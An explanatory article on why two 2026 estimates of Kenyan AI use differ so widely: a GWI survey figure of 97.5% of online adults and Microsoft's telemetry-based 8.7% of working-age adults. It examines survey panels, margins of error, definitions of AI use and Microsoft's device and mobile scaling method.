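# Kenya's AI usage: why one report says 97.5% and another 8.7%

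## What was reported about Kenya, and when?

Two estimates of how many Kenyans use artificial intelligence (AI) circulated in 2026. In one, 97.5% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over told a survey company that they had used at least one AI tool in the past month. In the other, Microsoft estimated that 8.7% of all Kenyans aged 15 to 64, online or not, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text, images or other content on request.

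The survey ranks Kenya first among the countries it covered. Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is about half the world average of 17.8% given in its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

### The order of events

Capital FM, a Nairobi broadcaster, published *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* on 13 August 2026, and ITWeb Africa published *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* at about the same time. On 14 August, Sean Whitehead put both the 97.5% and the 8.7% in the headline of *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (2026), on the news site iAfrica.com. Readers that week could reasonably have thought the finding was new.

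It was not new, as all three writers were working from Simon Kemp's *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (2026), a compendium of more than 600 pages on how people use the internet, phones, social media and AI. We Are Social, one of its two publishers, lists the Digital report, as we call it here, on its blog under 22 April 2026. Kemp presents it as a picture of the digital world in April 2026, which is true of its totals of internet and phone users, but the AI percentages come from research that the survey company GWI ran in the last quarter of 2025.

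Kenyan readers had the 97.5% figure within nine days of publication. Noel Nabiswa reported it on 1 May in *Tech envoy* (2026), a story in the national daily The Standard. The story was about a briefing that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, had held in Nairobi the day before. Aggrey Omboki also wrote about the figure in May for the Kenyan site Talk Africa.

Microsoft's first-quarter figures also came out in May, with Kenya at 8.7%. Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average* had earlier reported 7.8% for the first half of 2025 and 8.1% for the second half. By June, Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* (2026) had already addressed the puzzle in Whitehead's headline, comparing Kenya's two figures and pointing out that they count different things. When the August headlines appeared, the ranking was nearly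 four months old and the answers behind it were at least seven months old.

Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025, when GWI was collecting answers, is 8.1%. Using that figure instead of 8.7% makes the gap slightly wider, though the difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Kenya had led an earlier table in the same series. In July 2025, it ranked first for use of ChatGPT alone, at 42.1% of internet users aged 16 and over, as Nixon Kanali reported in *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (2025).

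Newer editions of both sources have since come out. Microsoft released second-quarter estimates for 147 economies in late September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The next Digital report, *Digital 2027*, followed on 21 October. It showed the worldwide share of online adults using some form of AI rising from 81.2% to 85.2%, and DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) repeats the newer figure. Newsbytes.PH's *PH ranks 5th in AI use; ChatGPT is 3rd most-searched Google term* (2026) reported that the Philippines came fifth of 53 countries with 94.4%. That score would have placed second in the April ranking, behind Kenya. More countries have moved closer to 100%, and Kenya's 97.5% dates from late 2025 and is no longer current.

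### The organisations behind the numbers

Press accounts credit the Digital report to different combinations of names. The survey was run by GWI, a market research company that asks internet users what they do, watch and buy, and sells the results, mostly to marketers. Manochi analyzed the results and wrote the report. In April, Kemp introduced Manochi as the new sponsor of the report series and the company that now manages its production. Kemp has led the series since it began in 2011, and says the team and the underlying methods have not changed. One of Kemp's colleagues at Manochi spent a decade at GWI, finally as its global vice-president of trends. The people who wrote up the survey therefore know it well, which helps them get the details right, but they are not outside reviewers of it.

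We Are Social, the co-publisher, is a social media advertising agency with about 1,200 staff, and is part of a larger group, Plus Company. DataReportal, which ITWeb Africa named as the publisher, is the website that hosts the series, along with thousands of other free reports on what people do online. Meltwater, which is named in coverage of other editions, sells media monitoring and consumer data. It was We Are Social's partner for the autumn reports, such as Meltwater's *Digital 2026* (2025).

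The 8.7% figure comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, a research programme that tracks how far AI has spread in each country and how that spread relates to economic progress. Microsoft calls the spread "AI diffusion" and each country's percentage its "AI User Share". Microsoft also sells AI products, so it has an interest in where people are and are not adopting them.

No national statistics office or university helped produce either number. That is no reason to discard them, but it helps explain whom each one counts. The Digital report is for marketers, and Kemp advises them more than once on which channels suit which age group. Someone planning an online campaign has little use for data on people who are offline, so internet users are the natural group to survey. Microsoft's researchers want to compare whole economies, and in its release the company emphasizes the gap between the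 richer "Global North", at 27.5%, and the "Global South", at 15.4%. Leaving out people without internet access would hide much of what the researchers are looking for.

### What "world's highest" means

Most of the coverage drew on these survey results. GWI says "markets" because a few of the places it covers are territories rather than countries.

| Market | Online adults who said they had used AI in the past month |
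|---|---|
| Kenya | 97.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 94.2% |
| Indonesia | 93.6% |
| All 54 markets | 81.2% |
| United States | 71.5% |
| United Kingdom | 62.8% |
| Japan | under 50% |

Kenya's score is the highest of the 54 markets surveyed. ITWeb Africa reported this in the body of its story, though the phrase "tops global AI usage rankings" in its headline suggests a wider comparison. The 54 markets are large economies that together hold more than 80% of the world's internet users, but well over a hundred countries are missing. Kemp suggests that internet users in those countries may be more likely than average to use AI, because people in less developed economies tend to score high. If so, a country that GWI has never surveyed could match Kenya's 97.5%, though it could not score much higher.

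Most of Africa is outside the survey. Besides Kenya, Capital FM listed Egypt at 93.4%, South Africa at 89.9% and Nigeria at 89.4%. All were above China (86.4%) and the 81.2% average. South-East Asia reached 91.8%, while Germany, France, Canada and Britain were near the bottom. Kenya is thus the extreme case of a general pattern in which internet users in Africa and Asia report more AI use than those in Europe and North America. Whatever explains that pattern probably also explains a good part of Kenya's result.

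Microsoft's table has a different order. The United Arab Emirates is first with 70.1%, and the United States is 21st with 31.3%. South Africa has the highest share in Africa, 23.1%, according to Reframed. Kenya is almost eight percentage points ahead of South Africa in the GWI survey, but in Microsoft's estimates South Africa's share is more than two and a half times Kenya's. This disagreement is sharper than the one in the headlines, because if Microsoft were stricter than GWI by the same factor everywhere, Kenya would still come first, with a lower score.

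### What a percentage of users depends on

A usage percentage is the number of users in a group (the numerator) divided by the number of people in that group (the denominator). The group might be all adults or only those who use the internet, and the number of users depends on what the researcher accepts as use.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 use the internet. Last month, 360 of those 400 came across AI in some form, even if only as the automatic summary above their search results, and 100 of them typed a question into a chatbot. The local paper could correctly report either that 90% of the town's online adults use AI or that 10% of the town's adults use AI chatbots. A reader who saw only those two headlines would think one of them had to be wrong.

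GWI's figure for Kenya is a share of online adults, while Microsoft's is a share of the whole working-age population. GWI's figure also includes people who use AI features inside other products. Kemp mentions Microsoft Office, Google Workspace, Canva and Adobe's graphics software as examples, alongside standalone tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft counts people who have used a generative AI product.

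The two figures also cover different periods. GWI asked about the past month, while Microsoft reports by quarter. A longer period includes more occasional users. Someone who tried a chatbot once in January counts as a user for the first quarter, but not in a March survey about the past month. Neither figure measures how often people use AI, so a student who consults ChatGPT forty times a day and a shopkeeper who opened it once each count as one user.

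GWI relies on self-report, meaning it asks people about their AI use. A questionnaire can cover every device a person owns, including a phone that no software company monitors, but the answers depend on memory and on what respondents think "AI" means. Some people will not realise that a search summary is AI, and others may say they use AI because it seems modern. The first error lowers reported usage and the second raises it, but they do not necessarily cancel out.

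Microsoft starts with telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, so its method doesn't rely on people remembering what they used. But Microsoft can observe only part of what people do and has to estimate the rest. It adjusts its records for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, share of people online and population size. Its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) applied this approach to 147 countries and regions. Our World in Data republishes the numbers on a page titled *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). "Estimated" is the right word, because the 8.7%, like the 97.5%, is not a head count of Kenyans.

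Because of these choices, a writer in the spring of 2026 could have called any of four percentages the world's rate of AI use. In the Digital report, 81.2% of online adults use some form of AI. Kemp applies that share to the roughly 4.95 billion people aged 16 and over who are online, which gives 4.02 billion users, or 48.6% of the world's population. Manochi's count for generative AI platforms alone is 2.42 billion, or 29.2% of the world's population, though Kemp warns that it may include some people twice. Microsoft's figure, for almost the same months, is 17.8% of the working-age population.

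The gap between the GWI and Microsoft figures is unusually large for Kenya, where GWI's percentage is about eleven times Microsoft's. It is between four and five times Microsoft's for the world as a whole, a little over twice for the United States, and only about a third higher for the United Arab Emirates. Surveys and usage records measure different things, but that general difference does not explain why Kenya's ratio is so much larger.

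## How did the survey arrive at 97.5%?

About 1,000 Kenyans filled in a GWI questionnaire on their phones in the last three months of 2025, and roughly 975 of them, or 97.5%, reported using AI in the past month. How to interpret that figure depends on how GWI found these people, which affects whether they resemble other online Kenyans, and on what the survey let them count as AI.

### How GWI finds its respondents

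The Digital report's AI percentages come from GWI Core, a survey that GWI runs every quarter in all 54 markets. In its methodology document, GWI (2024) explains that it first estimates how many people in each country use the internet and how those users divide by age, gender and education. It takes the figures from bodies such as the World Bank, the United Nations and national statistics offices, and projects past trends forward where recent data are missing.

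Countries define an internet user differently, and GWI has to use its sources' definitions. For Kenya, GWI lists people who "use the internet or own a smartphone", the same wording as for India and South Africa. This counts people who own a smartphone but never go online. They cannot answer an online survey, so the definition affects how many Kenyans the answers represent more than it affects the percentage itself.

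GWI then sets quotas. If women aged 25 to 34 make up 10% of a country's online population, they should make up 10% of the sample. In most markets the quotas cover only age, gender and education. GWI leaves out income, region and ethnicity because it often lacks reliable figures for the online population, and it uses education as a stand-in for income. It makes exceptions for a few countries, such as the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but mentions none for Kenya. A Kenyan sample could therefore meet every quota and still contain too many people from Nairobi.

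To fill the quotas, GWI typically uses between two and five online panel companies in each market. Each company has a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, usually for a reward such as money, loyalty points, vouchers, a donation to charity or entry into a prize draw. Some Kenyans may treat surveys as a source of income. Mobiworkx, a panel company with no known connection to GWI, promotes paid surveys to Kenyans as a way to increase their online earnings.

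The last step is weighting. GWI gives each member of a group more influence on the result if the group is too small in the sample, and less if the group is too large. Each Kenyan respondent represents about 22,000 internet users on average, compared with 5,000 in Britain and 82,000 in Nigeria. The 1,000 Kenyans in the sample therefore represent around 22 million people.

### What is particular to Kenya

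In most countries, GWI uses two versions of the questionnaire, a full one and a shorter one for phones. In Kenya, Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria, it runs only the phone version. GWI's *Core Surveys via Mobile Q4 2019* explains that too few people in these countries could be reached on computers and tablets to make a sound sample. A computer survey in Kenya would presumably have reached a wealthier and more office-based group, so the phone-only design is probably the better choice.

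Kenyans see only the phone version of the survey, so the AI question must be in it. According to GWI's *The mobile survey and the brand & media module*, every question in the phone version also appears in the full one, while some questions go only to about half of the people who complete the full version. GWI can therefore put the AI question to its whole sample in every country, and the comparison between Kenya and the UAE doesn't rest on a smaller subgroup.

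GWI offers its Kenyan questionnaire only in English, not in Swahili, the country's other official language. Respondents can choose between English and Arabic in the UAE, English and Tagalog in the Philippines, and Arabic and French in Morocco. The questionnaires in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa are also only in English.

The age range differs between countries too, and this affects the ranking. The Digital report describes its respondents as aged 16 and over, but in Kenya GWI interviews nobody older than 64. In 2024 it began interviewing people aged 65 and over in seven markets, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. GWI's release notes show that Germany, France, Italy, Spain and eight other markets followed in early 2025. Older people use AI much less. Kemp reports that 89.4% of internet users aged 16 to 24 worldwide use it, compared with less than 50% of those aged 65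 and over.

The different age limits make rich countries look a little further behind Kenya than they are, but most of the gap remains. GWI puts AI use in Britain at 62.8%. Based on the population table in GWI's methodology document, about a fifth of British internet users aged 16 and over are 65 or older. If 45% of that older group used AI (an assumed figure), the share among Britons aged 16 to 64 would be about 67%, and Kenya's lead over Britain would shrink from 35 points to 30. The age limits don't affect Kenya's lead over the UAE, where GWI also surveys only people up to 64.

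### Could Kenya have come first by chance?

Any sample will differ somewhat from the population it comes from. If GWI had picked its respondents at random from all online Kenyans, a standard formula would give the likely size of that difference:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who said yes, n is the number of people asked, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. A range calculated this way contains the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

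In an October 2024 document, GWI puts Kenya's sample at 1,000 people a quarter, or 4,000 a year, unchanged since 2018. The wave that produced the 97.5% came a year later, but the sample sizes have probably stayed about the same. That wave had more than 240,000 respondents worldwide, about a quarter of the annual total of 960,000 in the document.

For a share of 97.5% in a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 0.97 points, so the true share would probably lie between 96.5% and 98.5%. The UAE's 94.2%, from 1,750 people, has a margin of 1.1 points. Kenya's lead is 3.3 points, with a margin of about 1.5 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. Weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests, but it would have to multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by about five to bring the lead within the margin.

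The margin of error is small partly because the result is close to 100%. With the same 1,000 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of 3.1 points.

The lead is small in number of people, though. If 33 of the 1,000 Kenyans had answered no instead of yes, Kenya would have tied with the UAE. The formula accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for the possibility that 33 people misunderstood the question, hurried through it or gave the answer they thought someone wanted.

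### The trouble with panels

The formula also assumes that every online Kenyan had a known chance of being asked. A panel doesn't meet that assumption because its members volunteer. Someone who has never heard of paid surveys, or isn't interested in them, has no chance of being in the sample.

Weighting can correct this only in part. Suppose 70% of online Kenyan women aged 25 to 34 with secondary schooling used AI last month, but 95% of those on survey panels did. Even if GWI recruited the right number of these women from panels and weighted them perfectly, its result for the group would still be 95%. Surveying more panel members would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 70%.

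There are good reasons to expect GWI's Kenyan respondents to use AI more than other Kenyans, although nobody has published a measurement of the difference. People who join a survey panel are comfortable signing up for things online, and they have a good enough phone and enough data to complete a long questionnaire. Some are looking for ways to earn money online, which may also lead them to ChatGPT. An English-only questionnaire favours people who read English easily, who will also find AI tools easier to use. The education quota corrects for some of this, but two people with the same schooling can differ a lot in how much English they use.

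Rewards can influence who joins a panel and also how they answer, since people paid per survey have a reason to finish quickly. GWI removes respondents who finish too fast, and those who repeatedly tick every item in a list or choose the same option all the way down a grid. It also checks answers for consistency and reviews unlikely combinations, such as a 16-year-old with a doctorate. It automatically removes anyone who looks suspicious on three or more counts. The panel companies do their own screening beforehand.

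These checks are sensible, but they are better at catching careless respondents than at catching a single false answer. A person who has never used AI but ticks one plausible box will pass all of them. One check might push the figure up slightly, because GWI reviews people who choose "none of the above" too often, and someone who does very little online could honestly choose it often. GWI doesn't say how many such people it removes.

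Some pollsters include a decoy, an invented service, to catch false claims of use. The polling firm Blue Rose Research listed "Clarity by Axiom AI" among the real services in the questionnaire reproduced in Epoch AI's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point*. Anyone who claims to have used it is guessing or lying. Ipsos (2026) included a "Clarity AI", apparently for the same purpose, in a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults, and fewer than 0.5% chose it. This suggests that such false claims are rare among Americans on a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, but it is weak evidence about paid volunteers in Kenya. GWI's published list of checks doesn't mention decoys.

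Other African countries offer a rough test of whether the survey's design explains Kenya's score. Nigeria has the same phone-only, English-only questionnaire, the same number of respondents and nearly the same definition of an internet user. Its score was 89.4%, eight points below Kenya's. In Ghana, which also has the same design, only 31.9% of internet users aged 16 to 24 told GWI they had used ChatGPT in the past month, one of the lowest shares that Kemp mentions for that age group. In Morocco, the fourth phone-only country, the share was 82.3%. So the phone format and the English questionnaire do not automatically produce very high numbers. The panels may still differ, since GWI may use different companies in each country, or the same company may recruit differently.

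There is also some evidence that GWI's respondents as a whole do not wildly exaggerate. Their answers imply 1.03 billion monthly ChatGPT users in GWI's 54 markets. Kemp's separate estimate, which starts from a user count published by OpenAI, is about 1.15 billion worldwide. The two are reasonably close, given that the second includes children and countries outside the survey. But Kenyans are about 0.4% of GWI's sample, so an error in their answers would not noticeably change a worldwide total.

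GWI answers questions about coverage by saying that it represents online populations and doesn't claim to represent nations. It warns clients that where fewer people are online, those who are tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the country. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the survey leaves out offline Kenyans. But it doesn't address the online Kenyans who never join a panel, and the 97.5% is supposed to describe them too.

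### What counted as using AI

Kemp paraphrases the Kenyan result as the share who had "used at least one AI tool within the past month", so it is unclear whether respondents ticked products on a list, ticked activities or answered yes or no. The format could affect the result considerably, because a list reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, and a longer list reminds them of more. GWI asks the same questions everywhere but adapts answer options such as brand lists to each market, so if the AI question uses a list of products, Kenyans and Emiratis may have seen different lists.

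Changing a question's format can change GWI's results. In the second quarter of 2026, GWI stopped asking respondents to mark the sports events they had heard of and instead asked them to mark the ones they hadn't. Measured awareness rose for most events, and GWI advised clients not to compare the new figures directly with the old ones.

The word "AI" is another difficulty. When an expert group of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, discussed how official household surveys should ask about AI, some members warned that technical terms could mislead people, especially where many languages are spoken or literacy is low. The group agreed to keep such terms out of the questionnaires themselves. The concerns about language and literacy both apply to a survey that Kenyans can take only in English.

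Kemp is clearer that the figure includes embedded AI, meaning features built into office software and other products. Reframed adds the summaries that Google places above its search results. Kemp cites those summaries as a reason to believe the high totals, because they are hard to avoid and 79.3% of online adults visit a search engine each month. However, the summaries raise the figure only if people recognise them as AI.

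The definition is broad and a single use in the month is enough to count, so a figure near 100% is less surprising. Kenya's 97.5% is still remarkable, because it is slightly higher than the share of respondents across all 54 markets who had used at least one social network or messaging service in the past month (96.7%).

The definition of AI use makes a large difference to the global figure. In the same wave of the survey, 81.2% of online adults had used some form of AI, while 31.2% had used ChatGPT, the best-known AI product. The other 50% had used AI but not ChatGPT. Many will have used a different chatbot, particularly in China, where ChatGPT is blocked. Others will have used only embedded AI.

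Surveys of AI use also differ in the United States, where nearly everyone is online and leaving out the rest hardly matters. GWI found that 71.5% of online American adults had used AI in the past month. Ipsos asked a randomly recruited panel which AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, they had used in the past week, and half named at least one. The shorter period, the focus on specific services and the random recruitment are together associated with a difference of more than 20 points, though the two surveys don't show how much each contributed.

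### Four billion users, or 2.4 billion

The Digital report's two world totals are also defined differently. One counts 4.02 billion users of any AI, and the other counts 2.42 billion users of generative AI platforms. Kemp calculates them using quite different methods.

The larger total applies GWI's 81.2% to all the world's online adults, including those the survey missed. That rate may be too low for the countries GWI doesn't cover, as Kemp suggests, but it is probably too high for people over 64 in the many countries where GWI doesn't interview them. If panel members use more AI than other people, that would also inflate the total.

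Kemp then reaches the claim that more than half of humanity uses AI by also assuming that at least 10% of internet users under 16 do. That group numbers about 1.17 billion, so the assumption adds 117 million people and brings the total to almost exactly half of the world's 8.28 billion. The assumption is modest, and the true share may well be higher.

The smaller total depends little on GWI. Kemp starts with the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reports. Data from Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites and apps, show about 1.27 monthly users for every weekly one. That gives roughly 1.15 billion monthly ChatGPT users.

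Kemp next adds people who use other tools. According to Similarweb, just over 63% of visitors to a group of chatbot sites visited only ChatGPT. Kemp concludes that the other 37% do not use ChatGPT, which adds 662 million people and brings the running total to 1.81 billion.

This step, as Kemp describes it, counts some people twice. The 37% must include people who visited both ChatGPT and another chatbot, and the 1.15 billion already includes them. If 10% of all visitors used both, ChatGPT's users would be 73% of the total instead of 63%, and the total would be just under 1.6 billion. The 1.81 billion is better understood as an upper limit for this part of the calculation.

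Finally, Kemp adds about 610 million users in China, most of whom use domestic chatbots, using data from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that surveys internet use. Kemp describes this as 42.8% of China's internet users. But 610 million is 42.8% of about 1.43 billion, which is roughly China's entire population, so the percentage must refer to all Chinese people. This doesn't change the number of users added.

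The Chinese data also let us compare broad and narrow definitions within one country. Kemp infers from GWI's figure of 86.4% for late 2025 that more than a billion people in China use AI. CNNIC counted about 610 million generative AI users in December 2025. Its count isn't especially strict, since 41.4% of those users reached generative AI through assistants built into their devices, but Kemp's total is still more than one and a half times as large.

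Meltwater's October 2025 edition of the same series reported in its headline that more than a billion people used AI. It counted only standalone tools, though it noted that Google's AI search summaries alone already reached more than two billion users a month. By the April report, the figure had risen to 4 billion. Use did grow over those six months, but most of the increase came from counting embedded AI.

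### The ChatGPT ranking of 2025

The July 2025 table counted people who had used ChatGPT in the past month. Kenya's figure was 42.1%, just ahead of the UAE (42%) and Israel (41.4%), according to AI Everything Kenya's *Kenya Leads the World in ChatGPT Use, Surpassing Global Tech Giants*. Dealfish's *Kenya Leads the World in ChatGPT Usage, Report Reveals* (2025) reported that Egypt and Nigeria came 18th and 19th, and that Russia (10.8%), China (7.3%) and Japan (5.8%) were at the bottom.

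Kenya led this table by a tenth of a point, but with samples of 1,000 and 1,750, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points. Another sample taken in the same week could easily have put the UAE or Israel first. A fair headline would have said that Kenya was among the top few countries.

The next edition, published in October 2025, used answers from the second quarter of that year. Kenya was first again with 49.5%, PhilSTAR Life reported, followed by Brazil with 49.1%, Israel with 49% and Malaysia with 48.4%. The UAE fell to fifth with 44.7%. Kenya's lead was again too small to mean much. Its finishing at or near the top twice is better evidence, because a different set of countries came close each time. It doesn't rule out something unusual about the Kenyan panel, which would have affected both rounds in the same way.

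The 42.1% figure covers only ChatGPT, while the 97.5% figure covers every kind of AI, so the gap between them doesn't mean that AI use in Kenya more than doubled within a year. China's figures differ even more, at 7.3% in the ChatGPT table and 86.4% in the later one, largely because Chinese people use other tools. GWI also changed its questionnaire between the two, adding new questions about AI in the third quarter of 2025, after it had collected the answers for both ChatGPT rankings.

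Comparing the two ChatGPT figures is safer. The rise from 42.1% to 49.5% is 7.4 points, more than the margin of error of about 4.4 points for a change between two samples of 1,000. ChatGPT use among the Kenyans GWI can reach was therefore probably growing quickly in the first half of 2025.

In the spring of 2025, about half of Kenya's online adults said they used ChatGPT. By the end of the year, nearly all of them (97.5%) said they used AI of some kind. ChatGPT must have gained users in that time, but it is unlikely to have gained the entire other half. Kemp names countries where more than two-thirds of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past month, and Kenya is not among them. So a large part of the 97.5% probably used Gemini or another chatbot, or encountered AI only inside a product they already had.

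## How did Microsoft arrive at 8.7%?

Microsoft used records from Windows computers in Kenya rather than asking Kenyans whether they use AI. Its researchers calculated what share of the people on those computers had visited an AI site, then scaled the result to everyone aged 15 to 64, including the many Kenyans who have no computer.

Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. Their paper came out in November 2025 and is the technical report behind Microsoft's country figures. Its five authors work at the company's AI for Good Lab. They summarise AI User Share as a product of three factors:

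AI User Share = (% of Microsoft users who use AI) × (% of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

"Desktop" covers PCs of all kinds and tablets. The share of users who use AI comes from Microsoft's own records. The device figure combines those records with outside data, and the mobile factor comes entirely from outside data. Microsoft publishes the result for each country but not the three factors, so nobody outside the company can redo the calculation for Kenya. The example here therefore uses an invented country.

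### Who counts as an AI user

The researchers look for visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's own Copilot, and several Russian, Chinese and Korean assistants. The list also includes more specialised products, such as the image generator Midjourney and the tutoring tool Khanmigo. The inclusion of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, matters here because Microsoft (2026) describes its popularity as surging across Africa, helped by promotion and by partnerships with firms such as Huawei.

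The list leaves out most AI embedded in other products, which GWI's broader question includes. For example, it omits Google's search summaries and Canva. It includes Meta.ai, the website of Meta's assistant, but a Kenyan who uses the same assistant in WhatsApp on a phone leaves no record on a Windows computer.

Misra and colleagues then drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of total activity in a month, an average of three minutes a day, whether or not that activity involved AI. They reason that someone who barely appears in the records may do most things on another device or "in another product", so counting that person as a non-user of AI would make the figure unfairly low. They don't say exactly which Microsoft programs produce the records.

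The rule probably raises the estimate for Kenya a little. The researchers later multiply the share of regular users who use AI by a figure for all active devices, which assumes that light users are as likely to use AI as regular ones. Someone who uses a relative's laptop twice a month to fill in a form may be less likely to.

Another adjustment deals with people who refuse to send Microsoft their data. Where the opt-in rate is at or above the world average, the researchers use the country's own figure. Where it is lower, they mix in the world figure:

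adjusted share = own share × (a / A) + world share × (1 − a / A)

Here a is the country's opt-in rate and A is the world average. If a country's users opt in at half the average rate, its own figure gets half the weight. If that figure is 20% and the world averages 30%, the adjusted figure is 25%.

The researchers mention parts of Europe as the places where this matters most, but give no opt-in rate for Kenya. If Kenya's opt-in rate is below average, part of the country's 8.7% reflects the behaviour of computer users elsewhere.

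### From computers to people

In the invented country, 20% of regular Windows users visited an AI site. To turn that into a share of the population, the researchers need to know how many people have a computer.

Microsoft counts the Windows devices active each month and divides by Windows's market share, which it takes from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. If it counts 800,000 active devices and Windows has 80% of the market, the country has about a million PCs and tablets. Microsoft then divides that total by the working-age population to get the number of devices per working-age person.

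They don't use this ratio directly. In rich countries it can exceed one device per person, so they convert it to a scale:

device scale = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Misra and colleagues say that without the 0.1 minimum, estimates of AI use could be unrealistically low for countries with little technology.

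The floor has a large effect on countries with few computers. Suppose the lowest ratio in the world is 1 device per 100 people and the 90th-percentile ratio is 91 per 100. The invented country, with 6 per 100, scores 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.90 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the calculation proceeds as if 15% of its people had a computer instead of 6%. Multiplying 20% by 0.15 gives a desktop AI share of 3%, compared with 1.2% using the plain ratio. A country with 80 devices per 100 people would score 0.89, a much smaller increase relative to its actual ratio.

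Some upward correction is reasonable, because a count of devices misses people who may share a computer in a school, an office or a cybercafé. But the researchers chose the floor of 0.1 to avoid implausible results rather than measuring it, and a floor of 0.05 or 0.2 would change the estimate a great deal in countries with few computers. Kenya's place on the scale is unpublished. It is probably near the bottom, since GWI could not find enough people on computers there to survey. If so, the floor accounts for a sizeable part of the 8.7%.

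### From computers to phones

The records come mainly from computers, so Microsoft has to estimate AI use on phones. It takes StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country and assumes that AI use splits the same way. If phones generate 1.7 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI on phones is 1.7 times the share using it on computers.

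Adding the two shares would count some people twice, because many people use AI on both. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of the overlap, which they get by multiplying the two shares together. With d for the desktop share and m for the mobile factor, the full calculation is:

AI User Share = d + (m × d) − d × (m × d)

For the invented country, with a desktop share of 3% and a mobile factor of 1.7, this gives 3% + 5.1% − 0.15%, or about 8%. That happens to be close to Kenya's 8.7%, but the inputs are illustrative, and Microsoft may have used quite different ones for Kenya.

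If people in the invented country actually use AI on phones three times as much as the researchers assumed, the Windows records would be the same, but the mobile factor should be 5.1. The sum would then be 3% + 15.3% − 0.46%, or about 18%, which would move the country from well below the world average to slightly above it.

Multiplying the shares also assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. In the first example, this implies that only about 5% of the people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone. That is hard to believe, because someone who likes ChatGPT at work will often have it on their phone as well. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger and say this could lead to "a slight overestimation". The last column shows that it could be more than slight in a country like the invented one.

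| Mobile factor | AI users on phones | Total, with the researchers' overlap | Total if every computer AI user also uses AI on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 3.4 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| 5.1 | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% |

All six totals are consistent with the same observation, that 3% of people use AI on a computer.

### Why this matters more in Kenya

In a country where nearly every adult has a laptop, an error in the phone step has a limited effect, because most people who use AI on a phone probably also use it on a computer, where Microsoft may detect them. Where most people go online only by phone, Microsoft can't directly observe most potential users, so it estimates their AI use from the habits of the minority with computers and from the volume of web traffic.

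Web traffic is a poor guide to numbers of people. If one office worker opens 300 web pages a day on a computer, and ten people with small data bundles each open 30 on their phones, the traffic is equal and the mobile factor is 1, even though there are ten phone users for every computer user. A measure of web traffic may also miss activity inside apps, which many people use to reach ChatGPT or Gemini. Both problems would make Microsoft's estimate for Kenya too low.

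There is also an error in the other direction. Kenyans who have computers are more likely than others to be students or office workers, who have obvious uses for a chatbot. If phone-only users are less interested in AI, applying the computer owners' habits to them makes the estimate too high.

The researchers also limit the mobile factor. If a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead, presumably to stop a few odd readings from producing absurd results. They derived the threshold from the worldwide distribution, in which roughly a tenth of countries exceed it.

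But the rule also produces a sudden drop. If a region has an average ratio of 2, a country there with a desktop share of 3% and a ratio of 3.5 keeps its own ratio and gets an AI User Share of 13.2%. At 3.7 it crosses the threshold, the researchers use 2 instead, and the result falls to 8.8%, so more phone use leads to a lower estimate. Misra and colleagues don't list the countries that crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether Kenya is among them. A country that relies unusually heavily on phones is more likely to cross it, but Kenya's neighbours rely on phones too, which raises the average Kenya would have to exceed.

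### Kenya's figures over time

The full country table in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers three periods.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

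Kenya's share grew by about 11% between the first and last periods, while the world's grew by about 18%. By this measure Kenya is falling further behind, although more Kenyans use AI than before. In the last of the three periods, Kenya ranks 119th of 147 economies, level with Cameroon, Chad and three other Central African countries, while South Africa ranks 46th.

iAfrica named Namibia and Botswana as the next-highest African countries after South Africa, both at about 15%. Gabon and Libya, at 15.0% each, also belong there, slightly ahead of Botswana.

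MediaPost incorrectly described the second-quarter estimates, released on 21 September 2026, as a measure of daily AI use. The estimates were 18.8% for the world and 16.2% for the Global South, up from 15.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If Kenya's share rose in the same proportion as the Global South's, it would now be a little over 9%. This is a guess based on a regional trend, and Kenya's share has been growing more slowly than most.

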